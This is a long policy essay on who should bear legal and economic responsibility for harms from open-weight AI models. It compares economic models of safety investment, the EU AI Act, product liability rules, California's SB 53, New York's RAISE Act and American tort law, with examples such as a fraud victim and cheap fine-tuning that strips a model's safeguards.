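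Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can then skip safety work altogether, because the specialist has to make up the difference. Without the law, the specialist would raise such a system only to 0.25. The law forces it to reach 0.4, which still leaves it a small profit. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises, and the product is less safe than it was without the law.

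The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Floor | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 on the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

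Only floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire in this example. With a lower floor, skimping would lose the developer too much revenue, and a higher floor forces the product above its original level. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the specialist backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Minimum safety standards for both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. Without them, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. Legal standards make those promises credible, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

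A floor of 1 on the specialist alone makes the product just as safe, but it takes all of the specialist's profit. The model therefore shows that weak rules for specialists can make products less safe, but not that every rule for specialists does.

### A market in which it doesn't

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that regulation does not backfire. The model has one developer and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the fine. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers.

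The developer's training helps every firm at once, but it is less relevant to each firm's work than training on the firm's own data. Suppose 20 agencies each want the equivalent of 200 of their own training examples, which cost $10 apiece. The developer can collect general examples for $1 apiece, and n general examples are worth √n of an agency's own.

The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to collect 10,000 examples, which are as useful to each agency as 100 of its own, and for each agency to add another 100. The total cost is $30,000. But if the developer can capture only half of what it saves the agencies, it will stop at 2,500 examples. Each agency then has to add 150, and the total rises to $32,500. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer to collect more, but they won't do so if each negotiates its fee separately.

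The developer does too little in this example, but the chatbots end up equally safe because the agencies make up the difference. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the developer's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't reduce safety.

A legal floor never lowers total safety in Tsoy's model. If the law required the equivalent of 150 examples, nothing would change, because the agencies already want 200. A requirement of 300 would make the agencies add more without leading the developer to do less. But a very strict floor could make the chatbot unprofitable, causing agencies to stop using it or the developer to leave the market.

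Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents when it charges by the token. Suppose accidents cost an agency $100 a month, and a new law makes the developer pay $40 of that. The agency is $40 better off, so the developer can raise its fees by $40. Safety investment and profits stay the same. This is Coase's result again, and it depends on the two sides being able to bargain over the agency's safety work as well as the fee.

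The result changes if the law creates a new liability instead of dividing an existing one. A fine for accidents that better training could prevent makes both the developer and the deployer invest more. But if training can't prevent the accidents, the fine makes the product less profitable, so firms sell less of it and have less reason to make it safe.

### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to the fact that they did not directly model competition and bargaining. The order of events may matter more than either. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies set the revenue split before the developer does its safety work, so the developer can push work onto the specialist without compensating it. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee after the developer's safety work, and a firm with more safety work left to do will pay less for the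 AI model.

That change alone would stop a weak floor from backfiring in the earlier example, if the two companies negotiated a lump-sum fee that divided their combined gain. The floor would leave that gain unchanged if the developer kept up its work, and could shrink it but not increase it if the developer cut back. The developer would therefore have no new reason to do less.

In Tsoy's analysis, firms also aim for a fixed total, so they make up for a developer's cuts even when no law requires it. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the specialist adds the same improvement whatever it receives, unless a law forces it to add more, so the developer can shift work to the specialist only when there is a legal minimum.

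Neither paper uses data from real contracts. Published prices for hosted models, which developers can change at any time, are closer to Tsoy's account, while a long contract with a fixed share of revenue is closer to the account by Laufer and colleagues. A regulator worried that regulation will backfire could avoid most of the risk by setting the minimum standard for deployers above what careful deployers already achieve.

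### What survives when the weights are free?

Both papers focus on companies that share revenue or pay fees. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no contact with its developer, so the conclusions about free weights are mostly inferred from the formulas.

The backfiring disappears if the developer gets no share of the specialist's revenue. In the model, such a developer has no commercial reason to work on safety, so it has no safety work to cut when the law regulates the specialist. The specialist does all the work and still reaches 0.5. But reaching 1 would cost the specialist its entire revenue of 1, whereas the two would spend a combined 0.5 if they split the work equally.

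A floor on the developer would lower that cost, but the developer would pay 0.25 and receive nothing, so in the model it would stop building the system. Many real developers, though, could pay from other income.

The waste in Tsoy's market gets worse if the developer captures none of the savings. The developer then collects no examples, each agency collects all 200, and the total cost rises from $32,500 to $40,000. In a brief discussion of open weights, Tsoy assumes that firms using them get no extra safety training from the developer, and concludes that these firms would generally end up with less total safety. But some open-weight developers do provide that training, for the sake of their reputation or their paying customers.

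Whom the law holds liable also matters again when a model is free to download, because the developer charges no fee that it could raise to pass its share of the liability on to deployers.

Both models also assume that firms gain from safety, either because customers pay for it or because the firm suffers from its own accidents. This limits how well they apply to the most serious harms. The assumption fits a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice, but not the case of the pensioner, since the email company's customers may not pay more for a service that protects strangers from fraud. If nobody was investing in that kind of safety anyway, a weak rule can't reduce the investment. Backfiring is therefore less of a worry for externalities than for ordinary product quality.

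In both models, the specialist can also only add safety, whereas a person who modifies an open-weight model can remove it, sometimes by accident. A minimum safety standard for developers is most useful for properties that are hard to undo, such as the absence of dangerous biology from the training data, and much less useful for a model's tendency to refuse requests.

### The price of openness

A developer also decides how much to share, and regulation can affect that decision. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a scale covering weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The more a developer shares, the less it costs a deployer to adapt the model. On this scale, raising openness from 0 to 0.5 cuts that cost by a third.

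Sharing also makes it easier for the deployer to switch to a rival's model later. But a deployer that has spent a year learning one model's quirks can adapt that model more cheaply than a rival's, which gives it a reason to stay. If this effect is strong, the developer may charge a low fee at first to get the deployer started, and restrict openness just enough to keep the deployer's business.

A law requiring full openness can undermine this plan. The developer can no longer expect to keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low introductory fee. In the paper's illustrative example with a strong learning effect, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the deployer does 42% less initial work adapting the model, even though the model has become easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when it leaves society worse off overall. The trap arises only under some conditions,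 and it can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with other models.

Xu and colleagues leave safety out of their model, so any lesson about safety is an inference. One is that a developer may withhold information that deployers need to use an AI model safely, because that information would also help its competitors. Another is that a developer could share less if sharing more increased its duties. Giving sensitive test results to a regulator in confidence would reduce both problems, though deployers would still need a usable summary.

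### Duties for developers, modifiers or neither

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare practical ways to deal with risky modifications. They use "downstream developer" to mean anyone who changes another organisation's model, including by connecting it to new tools.

Regulating modifiers directly lets a regulator act against the person who made a model dangerous. Well-meaning modifiers also learn what to check. But there are thousands of modifiers, from students to multinationals, and a fixed compliance cost hurts the smallest most. Many don't know enough about the original model to judge whether they have made it riskier. If all of them had to write formal safety arguments, there might not be enough experts to write or review them.

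Regulating only the original developer keeps the number of regulated companies small. Developers are usually better funded, and several already test how their models behave after fine-tuning. But no developer can predict every modification, and a company might avoid the rules by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning it is forbidden to do itself. A cautious developer might also ban harmless modifications.

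Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many duties of this kind are impractical for open models, since the developer can't monitor people who modify the model or cut off their access after release. The developer can still test what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model, leave a margin for error and publish what it learned.

The third option is to add no new rules and rely on guidance and ordinary lawsuits. Lawsuits can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and they cost little where no harm occurs. But courts develop the law slowly, and a victim may struggle to prove who was careless. The policy writer Dean Ball argues that lawsuits suit the use of AI better than frontier development. His argument is fair for a clinic or a bank, because a court can compare it with others in the same business, while frontier developers have few settled practices to compare. But this better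 supports requiring developers to test their models than leaving them alone, since a deployer sued over a hacking tool can't change how somebody else trained it.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone, and making developers consider likely modifications whenever the law requires them to assess risk. They would regulate modifiers only if evidence of harm builds up. A modifier would then have duties if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards. Other good reasons to suspect a serious risk would also count, such as a warning from the developer, a large gain in ability at dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of computing power.

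Modifiers covered by the law would have to register and show either that their change did not create an unacceptable risk or that they had dealt with that risk. The computing threshold for modifiers could start at 10% of the threshold for original models. Since fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, most modifiers would fall far below it.

The hobbyist who fine-tuned Inkling to write more persuasively would probably be exempt, because they didn't know they were weakening its safeguards. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose would be covered, even if doing so cost only $200. That person is unlikely to register, but the rule would give a regulator clear grounds to act against them and ask hosts to remove the model.

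### What should developers tell deployers?

Good documentation could have helped the hobbyist more than a legal duty would. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers should explain a model's abilities and limits, say which modifications are likely to be risky, and recommend ways to test the modified model. Modifiers would then update the documents to describe their own changes instead of writing new ones.

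Useful documentation for an open-weight model would state which dangerous material the developer removed from the training data, how easily fine-tuning weakens the safeguards and which hazardous abilities the developer tested for. It could include a set of requests that the original model refuses. The hobbyist could run those requests through the new version in an afternoon and notice that it now answered many of them. The email company could run them before choosing a model.

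This is one of the few duties that work about as well for open models as for closed ones, because it doesn't require the developer to control anything after release. It fails if the information gets lost when people copy and rename models, so hosts would need to keep it attached to derivatives. It also doesn't stop someone who wants the dangerous version.

### Dividing duties by type of harm

If responsibility follows control, as Buytaert proposes, the choice between developer and deployer depends on where the danger came from.

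| Source of the harm | Example | Main duties beforehand | Who should pay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect or dangerous ability in the base model | The model can give expert help with a biological weapon | The developer filters data, tests the model and delays or withholds it if necessary | The developer, if it was careless |
| A modification | Someone removes the safeguards, or trains the model on dangerous biology | The modifier tests the new version and discloses the changes; the developer tests for predictable ones | The modifier |
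| Unsafe deployment | A clinic lets the model change prescriptions without a doctor's approval | The deployer limits the model's access and keeps a person in charge of risky decisions | The deployer |
| Deliberate misuse | A fraudster writes messages posing as a bank | The user must not do it; deployers and hosts that run the model watch for abuse and close accounts | The user |

The party that pays first may have a claim against another party. If the developer falsely said it had tested the model on prescriptions, and the clinic relied on that statement, the developer should bear part of the loss. Likewise, if a modifier hid the removal of safeguards and a deployer trusted the modifier's description of the model, the modifier should bear part of the deployer's loss.

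Small developers would keep most of their freedom under this division. A university that trains a weak model from scratch would have little to test for, and a volunteer who compresses a model would mainly have to pass on its documentation. But someone who deliberately creates a tool for making abuse images, even on a small budget, would be responsible for it.

The pensioner's case involves both a modification and deliberate misuse. The fraudster should repay her. If the fraudster has vanished, the email company should be considered next, because it could have monitored the account and noticed thousands of messages that mentioned a bank. The hobbyist should pay only if a reasonable person would have tested the new version before publishing it. There is little reason to hold Thinking Machines liable unless it knew that ordinary fine-tuning would cause this problem and said nothing, since almost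 any model that writes well can write a fraudulent email.

Responsibility for an attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 would be harder to assign. The attacker should pay but probably couldn't. There might be no deployer, because the attacker could run the model privately, and no modifier if the original model were capable enough. Only Z.ai would have had a chance to reduce the danger, but hacking skill is hard to filter out of a model. Its realistic duties would have been to test the model, warn the makers of widely used software and give them time to prepare before publishing the weights. If Z.ai had done all that and an attack still succeeded, a rule based on carelessness would leave the victims with the loss, unless they had insurance or the state compensated them.

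## Which developers do the laws reach?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States put their heaviest duties on organisations that train very large models, and they leave out almost everyone who modifies one. The EU's AI Act covers many more developers than California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Under all three, publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from the heaviest duties. But the threshold in the two American laws is so high that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models anyone can download, probably falls below it.

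### What it costs to cross a threshold

All three laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data before anyone uses the model.

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens) and cost $5.6 million. The table applies the same ratio of cost to operations to estimate the cost of a training run at each compute threshold in the laws.

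| Training compute | What it means | Rough cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: the model normally counts as general-purpose | $170,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU: the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk | $17 million |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York: the model counts as a frontier model | $170 million |

A whole project costs several times as much as its final training run. Even at that cost, a small company could cross the lowest threshold, but only a rich one could cross the highest.

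### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess doesn't count, however large it is. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must write technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

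Many developers have crossed this threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and non-profits doing research, which it didn't consider typical of the developers the Act should cover.

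The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it matches the most advanced ones.

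Developers of open-source models get a partial exemption. They don't have to write the two sets of documentation, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because a model's weights reveal little about its training data. That should be easy for Ai2 and the Swiss universities, which already publish their training data.

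The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying, although it may require credit and forbid some clearly dangerous uses. A licence that restricts companies above a certain number of users doesn't qualify, which would rule out Meta's Llama 3.2 licence. A developer may sell optional services alongside the free model, as DeepSeek does with its API.

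The open-source exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. Its developer then has to meet every obligation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Openness therefore reduces the paperwork the Act requires for ordinary models, but not the safety work it requires for the most capable ones.

The EU AI Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free model can qualify, for example if a company gives it away to attract customers. A hobbyist with nothing to sell may not be covered. If a developer uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site. If many people train a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them. That gives regulators somebody to hold responsible for a project such as Covenant-72B, whose contributors pooled chips across many locations.

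### When does a modifier become a developer?

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $1.9 million. Arcee could have afforded that, but hardly any hobbyists could. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the rule.

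A modifier who crosses the threshold mostly has to document only the change and any new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

The threshold also depends on how much the original developer discloses. If DeepSeek had kept its figures secret and a modifier couldn't estimate them, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, or about $57,000 of computing. Because DeepSeek published the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, the threshold is about 33 times higher for people who build on its model.

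The Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is only an indicator, and a poor one for the most worrying modifications. Undoing a model's training to refuse requests can cost less than $200, about one ten-thousandth of the $1.9 million. Doing this to Kimi K3.1 Pro could change its risk a great deal while staying far below the threshold.

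Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a lower figure for a different purpose. They want regulators to count fine-tuning compute toward a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. They wrote the proposal for a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since revoked, but the reasoning would apply to other laws.

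For DeepSeek-V3, 15% would cost about $840,000, still far more than most modifiers spend. The 14.4% also describes general performance, not skill at a particular task. Pistillo and Villalobos also show that three families of models scored higher after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute. Williams and colleagues cite research on inexpensive techniques, including fine-tuning and giving a model tools, most of which improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

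A law can reach people who modify models in dangerous ways more directly by banning what they do. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. Such an offence needs no compute threshold, so it can apply to one person with a gaming computer. It also doesn't affect the thousands of people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

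### The EU's new liability rules

The AI Act lets regulators impose fines but doesn't compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

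The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer publishes a free model that reads medical scans, and a company builds it into a product for clinics. If a defect in the model injures a patient, the company may have to pay, but the volunteer won't. This matches the economic argument for placing liability on a party that can insure itself and include the cost in its prices.

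The exclusion helps hobbyists much more than Moonshot or DeepSeek, since a company that publishes weights to promote its paid services is probably acting commercially. Courts will have to decide whether weights alone count as open-source software when the developer keeps the training code and data secret.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become its manufacturer under the directive. The directive sets no compute threshold for this, so a company that changes a model and sells it could be liable even if the AI Act doesn't cover the change.

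The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. The pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudulent email couldn't use it. She would also struggle to show that the model was defective, because a model that works properly can write a convincing email.

### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much more ambitious bill than the state's current law. Opponents said that the extra liability would hurt startups, that Meta might stop publishing the models those startups depended on, and that a fixed threshold would soon cover harmless models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

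The final text would have covered a new model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and spent more than $100 million on them. A student or small startup could not have trained a covered model by accident. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote at the end of 2024 that no known model had crossed 10²⁶.

Opponents had better grounds for worry earlier in the year. A May 2024 draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so it would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as training methods improved. Adding the $100 million test largely answered this objection, but it didn't address the fear that Meta would stop publishing, because Meta could easily spend $100 million.

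The bill set a separate threshold for modifiers, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. At DeepSeek's prices, that much computing would have cost about $51 million, so nearly all modifiers would have fallen below the compute threshold. A version fine-tuned with less computing counted as a derivative of the original, as did an exact copy or a copy combined with other software. The bill required the original developer to consider the risks of these derivatives too, which is much harder when anyone can download the weights.

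Modifiers still faced some uncertainty. A state agency could have changed the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, so a company planning a large project couldn't be sure which rule would apply when it finished. The definitions were also a poor fit for someone who used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations but paid less than $10 million. That would have been unlikely in 2024 but more plausible after a few years of falling prices.

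Newsom asked in his veto message whether a law should depend at all on the cost and number of computations, or instead on a system's actual risks. The question was fair, but California's next law kept the compute threshold.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

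Most of the other duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of companies under common control. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have duties but would face no fine under the law for ignoring them.

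SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. A person or company that modifies a model seems to count as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

The law covers a narrow set of harms. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A model's attack on Firefox might not qualify if a person closely directed it, even if the damage was enormous. Abuse images and the pensioner's loss fall far outside the definition.

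The law is stricter for open-weight developers than it first appears, because a developer can disregard the risk from publicly available information only if that information is available from a source other than a general AI model. It can't dismiss a risk on the grounds that a rival's downloadable model would give the same answer. This partly solves the problem of each developer truthfully reporting that its model adds only a little danger to what the last release made possible.

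Legislators weakened SB 53 to win over its opponents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold. SB 53 also doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out. Victims can still sue under other laws.

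New York's law is now very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

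The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds as California. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with the state and share the cost of running the system. The Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. It doesn't let victims sue over violations, and developers can still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

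Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. An early bill text from the New York State Senate covered models distilled from a frontier model, however little computing the distillation took. The amended definition omits distilled models, so a developer that trains a model on a frontier model's outputs faces no duties unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

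### Which models do the laws cover?

The table compares several open-weight models with the thresholds. The estimates use the developers' figures for active parameters and training tokens, where these are known. The estimate for Apertus and the limits for Trinity Large and gpt-oss-120b come from GPU-hours and the speed at which DeepSeek trained V3. These figures include little or no reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of compute.

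| Model and developer | Training compute | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 6 × 10²² | Normally not general-purpose | Too small |
| Covenant-72B, Templar | 5 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Too small |
| Olmo 3, Ai2 | Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ | General-purpose | Too small |
| Trinity Large, Arcee | Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ | General-purpose | Too small |
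| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ | General-purpose | Probably too small, though OpenAI has duties for its largest models |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Too small |
| Apertus 70B, Swiss universities | About 7 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Too small |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek | Above 10²⁵ if trained on more than 34 trillion tokens | Possibly systemic risk | Probably too small |
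| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | About 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk | Probably too small |

The EU's two levels separate these developers fairly well. Every model from a small or non-profit developer falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, while Kimi K3.1 Pro is well above it. The Kimi estimate assumes 45 trillion training tokens, but the model would cross that level with 16 trillion.

Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to cross the American compute threshold through pre-training alone. Reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference, and Moonshot used much more of it for K3.1 Pro than for K3. But K3.1 Pro's total compute would still have to be more than three times the estimate to cross the threshold. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, K3.1 Pro hacked about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If the estimate is roughly right, neither state law would cover one of the most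 dangerous models anyone can download, even if Moonshot were based in San Francisco.

### What might Congress change?

Federal law could replace both state laws, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law overrides it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made several proposals, but Congress hadn't passed any.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described a new proposal as focused on developers of powerful frontier models, with most deployers outside its direct scope. The FRONTIER Act followed in July as House bill 9925. Restrepo says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*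 (2026) that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

A draft under negotiation in the Senate would go further. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block a model is especially valuable for open weights, because blocking is ineffective once the weights are published. A duty of care could matter just as much, depending on whether victims could sue under it and whether it covered harm done by people unconnected to the developer.

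### What might an American court do?

Until Congress acts, a victim in the United States mostly has to rely on tort law. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have started to hear the first large group of tort cases about general AI models. The cases he cites are against companies such as OpenAI and Character Technologies, which run chatbots for their users. They provide little guidance for cases about open-weight models, where the developer has no contact with the user and a third party may have changed the model.

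A developer would struggle to defend a negligence claim if it had found a serious danger before release and ignored it. It would have a good defence if it had filtered its training data, tested what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model, and released the model in stages. The value of a free model to researchers and small firms could also count in the developer's favour.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would let people recover damages for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. This could help the victim of an AI agent that commits fraud on its own initiative, but it would help the pensioner less, because a person chose to deceive her and used the model only to write the message.

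The second is a malfunction rule. If a model did something close to an intentional crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further proof of carelessness. For an open-weight model, the victim would probably first have to show that it still behaved as it did when the developer published it. If the hobbyist's changes caused the malfunction, it is weak evidence that Thinking Machines was careless.

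Product liability is a separate branch of law that covers defects in products. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the limits on its scope, along with storing and transmitting weights. The law is hard to apply to these cases partly because it developed around businesses that sell physical goods, while a university that releases a model is giving away a file.

Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts should treat AI as a product because it can do harm on such a large scale. The law has adapted before: in the early twentieth century, usually only a buyer could sue a manufacturer, until a case about a defective Buick opened the way for claims by drivers and even injured pedestrians. Like those pedestrians, people harmed by an AI model often neither bought nor used it.

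Most American courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and some require the victim to identify a safer design that would have kept the benefits. That requirement could work well for open-weight models. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims could point to the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, which lacked the dangerous knowledge but did just as well on unrelated subjects. Victims of fraud would find it much harder to describe a safer model that writes business letters but can't write fraudulent ones.

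Sharkey also thinks developers could be liable for foreseeable changes that others make to their models. The US Supreme Court has held that a turbine maker could be responsible for failing to warn workers about asbestos in parts that another manufacturer added. By analogy, a developer that learns people are fine-tuning its image generator to make child abuse material might have a duty to warn or add safeguards.

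Developers can't add new safeguards to copies of open weights that people already have, and a warning wouldn't stop people who want to make abuse images. The duty is therefore useful only before release or when the person modifying the model means well.

### Do these rules entrench large firms?

One objection to rules for developers is that they protect the companies rich enough to follow them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can burden smaller actors more. If compliance cost $2 million, it would add 10% to the $20 million Arcee spent on its models but equal only 0.06% of what Moonshot raised in July 2026.

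The laws in force mostly avoid this problem by leaving small developers out. Arcee has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so those laws raise costs for its largest rivals but not for Arcee. In the EU, it would have to write a copyright policy and a training summary, plus more documentation if its licence didn't qualify for the exemption. That would take time and perhaps a lawyer, but it would cost far less than a programme of safety tests.

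The EU's maximum fine can take a larger share of a small company's turnover than of a large one's. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore owe three-quarters of it, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe at most 3%, or €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose much smaller fines and has promised a proportionate approach, but a cautious founder may plan for the maximum.

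Insurance could also favour large firms. Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws require developers to buy insurance, but courts could lead them to buy it by making them pay for more of the harm. Small firms would then pay more per customer for cover than large ones, as Erdil concedes. The objection about entrenching large firms is therefore stronger against broad liability than against the testing and disclosure rules that legislators have passed.

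A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it can also exempt companies that can afford safety work, because money from investors isn't revenue. Thinking Machines, for example, raised about $2 billion before it released Inkling. A laboratory with that much funding but little revenue could spend $170 million on a training run and still avoid most of SB 53's duties. Counting funding as well as revenue would close this gap without affecting university groups or hobbyists.

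Exempting less capable models is a better protection if the threshold keeps up with the technology. Compute thresholds become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers can cross them. If prices fell by 30% a year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $29 million after five years instead of $170 million. Meanwhile, better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, so dangerous models can stay below the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that this second problem already exists.

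Distillation makes this problem worse. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, and recommend that regulators account for this. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute when a model answers can replace about 99% of its training compute. With an open-weight model, the user provides that extra compute, so it won't appear in the developer's records.

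Legislators expected their thresholds to become outdated. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous enough to need another law. But the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation.

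For open-weight models, 10²⁵ operations is the better of the fixed thresholds now in use. If California and New York adopted it, their laws would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro and still leave out Arcee, Ai2 and the Swiss universities. The states would need to raise the threshold as small developers reached it, or add a test of what a model can do.

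## What if the developer is in another country?

Collecting money from a rich developer abroad can be as hard as collecting it from a poor one at home. Even if California's law covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, the state would struggle to make Moonshot follow it, and a victim who won a lawsuit against the company might never be paid. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai train the strongest open-weight models, so this is a large gap in any rule aimed at developers. Governments can still regulate the companies within their borders that host, use or buy those models, and they can restrict the supply of chips. But these measures don't stop someone who already has a copy from running it privately.

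### Winning in court and still not getting paid

Suppose an American hospital wants to sue a Chinese developer over an attack on its records. An American court can usually hear the case only if the developer deliberately did business in the United States or aimed its conduct there. Selling subscriptions to Americans would probably count, but putting a free file on a website might not.

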